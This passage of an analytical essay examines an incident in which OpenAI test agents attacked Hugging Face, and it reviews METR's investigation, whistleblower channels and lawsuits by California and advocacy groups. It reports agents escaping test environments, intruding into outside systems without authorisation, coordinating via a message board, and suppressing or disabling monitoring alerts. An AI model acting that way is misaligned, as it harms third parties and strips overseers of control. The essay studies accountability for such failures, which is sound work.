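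METR took no fee, although it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, who depended on factories for their fees, METR depends on AI companies for access. The investigators knew that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents. In an unusually frank disclosure, they say this influenced their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

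OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public. It allowed the investigators to publish 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company contained more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the public report notes it.

Some readers wanted much more from the review. In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one warned that the method would "fail catastrophically" in a truly dangerous case. Another compared the review to the investigation of Sam Altman after OpenAI's 2023 boardroom crisis, which the commenter considered close to a cover-up. A reply pointed out that OpenAI had twice extended the investigators' access. The comparison seems unfair to METR, which published its terms and its doubts, but under those terms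 OpenAI did avoid some of the most embarrassing questions.

METR had called for more the day before it reached the agreement, when it published a description of what such investigations should establish. This included which safeguards were active at the time, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that its review didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern.

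Outside assessors had identified this kind of danger about two months before the attack. In May, METR published a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments. No law required the companies to fix the problems the assessors had found. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, later called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and thought it might be the last one.

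OpenAI used other experts to examine its security. It says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings and was among the outside experts who assisted its lawyers. OpenAI might therefore claim that CrowdStrike's work is privileged. Capital One failed with a similar argument after its data breach, while Target mostly succeeded. If OpenAI succeeds, the state may find it easier to get evidence about how the agents behaved than about why the safeguards failed.

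### Employees and whistleblower channels

No public evidence shows that a whistleblower channel played any part. Hugging Face detected the attack itself, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents after an automatic alert. Someone may still have used a channel without it becoming known, since SB 53 doesn't make such reports public.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The warning suggests that people who knew the company well took the danger seriously, but it doesn't identify a faulty safeguard or an alert that managers ignored. Like Jan Leike's remark about "shiny products" in the ChatGPT cases, it is better evidence of general concern than of a particular failure.

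A stronger reporting channel might not have helped much. If an engineer had gone to the Attorney General in May about test agents using the internet without permission, SB 53 might not have protected the engineer, because at that stage the agents' behavior could have seemed a nuisance rather than a catastrophic danger.

The engineer might also not have known what the security staff would discover in June and July. Whistleblowers are most useful when one person understands a danger and managers ignore it. But OpenAI says that different teams held different parts of the evidence. An auditor who could interview all of them would have had a better chance of combining it. This is a reason to support the organisation-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues propose.

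Employees did talk to outsiders once the attack was public. Warner said he had spoken with some of them, and METR's investigators interviewed nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI staff also gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and revealed that the agents had organised themselves through a message board. OpenAI cooperated with the interviews and the talk, so they don't show that employees could safely have revealed what the company wanted to keep secret.

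### California's investigation and lawsuit

State attorneys general didn't need an incident report to begin their inquiries. In August, 15 states asked OpenAI to be transparent about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California had opened a formal investigation by early September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

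Attorney General Rob Bonta already had some influence over OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) summarises a Politico report that Bonta had approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 in return for binding security commitments. One commitment was to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model. The committee's records might show whether anyone senior had examined the test environment.

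On 16 November California sued OpenAI in San Francisco for unfair competition and public nuisance, under laws much older than SB 53. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant and restitution for anyone who lost money (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

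The unfair competition claim uses OpenAI's own safety assurances against it. According to the state, the company told the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. Other states had used Meta's public statements in much the same way, and the approach suits a case without injured victims.

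The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret because the cases could range from harmless deviations to serious intrusions.

If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation and both OpenAI entities had to pay, the penalties would total only $400,000. But California courts can also count misleading statements as separate violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. OpenAI could therefore owe much more for any misleading public statements than for losing control of its agents.

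Public nuisance law lets the state act against a condition that endangers the community, without waiting for an injured person to sue. It is one of the few forms of liability that might reach a developer whose unmonitored model hasn't hurt anyone yet. Such claims have had mixed results in California. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes despite knowing the danger, and they later settled for $305 million. In 2021 a judge in Orange County rejected nuisance claims against manufacturers of opioid painkillers. OpenAI may argue that an attack on one company, which is now over, isn't a continuing danger to the public.

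California responds that the danger has continued. Boone reports that the state cites OpenAI's announcement in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's agents could do this themselves, whereas in the hypothetical Calder example the engineers switched off the monitoring. The state also cites a research report, published a month later, in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

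Both disclosures came from OpenAI, so developers' lawyers could conclude from the lawsuit that candour increases their legal risk. There is little sign of this so far, since OpenAI made both disclosures after the state had opened its investigation. The company may be less forthcoming when others choose the questions. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation and withheld details about "the full universe of incidents". According to the state, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages that described some incidents only in general terms.

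OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General and will continue to. A judge can now settle disputes about what OpenAI must hand over, which neither METR nor the readers of its blog posts could do.

The state's account also says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. This needs checking because, according to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alert on 19 July started the inquiry, and Hugging Face then helped to confirm the connection. The difference matters because relying on the victim to discover such a failure is a much bigger problem than the poor monitoring shown by discovering it six days late.

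OpenAI's public defence relies partly on the outside review. A spokesperson said the company had published a detailed technical report, "commissioned and published a separate independent report", notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. But METR didn't assess the safeguards OpenAI had in place in July, which are central to the state's case. Its review is some evidence that OpenAI was open about how the agents behaved, but very little evidence that it had taken reasonable care. A judge or jury that treated the mere existence of the review as a sign of good safety work would repeat the error Edelman and colleagues found in employment cases.

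The spokesperson also complained that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. METR's study in May lends this some support. The complaint is a reason to investigate the other companies too, but it is a weak defence, because a whole industry can be careless, as Judge Hand observed in *The T.J. Hooper*.

California Attorney General Bonta's office announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), arguing that the public shouldn't bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. This is the standard economic argument for liability. How much of that cost the suit moves to OpenAI will depend on the remedy, and an order to improve its monitoring could matter more than the fines.

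### The advocacy groups' suit

Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, prepared a broader case in mid-November. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business as defendants alongside OpenAI. The groups use the same unfair competition law as the state but ask only for a court order to change the companies' conduct, because private claimants can't collect the civil penalties.

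The groups argue that the attack on Hugging Face was one of many incidents. They say one OpenAI agent tried to hack a university's digital library and another accessed an Australian government health database without authorisation. They also cite a false tip to the Philadelphia police and a bypassed paywall around vote counts in Georgia, both involving Anthropic's models. By their account, press reports had described companies investigating dozens of such events, then hundreds and eventually thousands.

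The groups also quote a document that securities law required Anthropic to file before selling its shares to the public. In it, the company warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. The groups could then use this frank statement about the limits of liability in a safety case.

Since 2004, private claimants, unlike the Attorney General, have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing that it diverted staff time to respond to the practice. Even if the groups meet the test, a judge may hesitate to supervise five companies' research based on incidents that differ so much in seriousness.

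The groups' suit, unlike California's, could still bring out records from Google, Meta and SpaceX if it reaches discovery. In late July, KQED found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed a failure of containment. The records might make clearer whether the other three companies had fewer incidents or just said less about them.

### Which links held

Disclosure led fairly quickly to official action. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI identify its own agents, OpenAI's announcement prompted questions from the states, and California's investigation revealed the figure of more than 80. But no AI reporting law started this sequence. Hugging Face chose to publish, and OpenAI then had good reason to come forward because Hugging Face had already found traces of OpenAI's systems.

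The most valuable evidence came from the victim, Hugging Face, which had its own records. Forlini reports that Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's, with code and evidence from its systems. METR's review relied on what OpenAI supplied, but METR could use Hugging Face's account to check when the attack ended. SB 53's reporting duty relies on what a developer notices, and California says it is still waiting for much of what it demanded. When agents misbehave only inside their developer's systems, no outsider has comparable records, so all these checks may miss the same incidents.

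Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim. It understands AI, detected the attack within days and was willing to talk about it. A small hospital might not have noticed the attack, or might have restored its systems without telling anyone. The incident therefore probably makes discovery look easier than it usually is. Histories of scandals are also unrepresentative, because they make safeguards look worse than they usually are.

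It is too early to say whether liability changed OpenAI's behaviour. The company stopped running the main model on 25 July and had begun to strengthen its safeguards long before California sued. It may have acted because of concern about its reputation, fear of a lawsuit or alarm among its staff. No court had ruled on the state's claims by early December, less than three weeks after it sued.

Like the Vioxx history, this case can't meet the strict test for complements, but it could still provide one useful measurement. If the court makes OpenAI hand over its records of the incidents, the state could count how many the company had to report under SB 53 and how many it did report.
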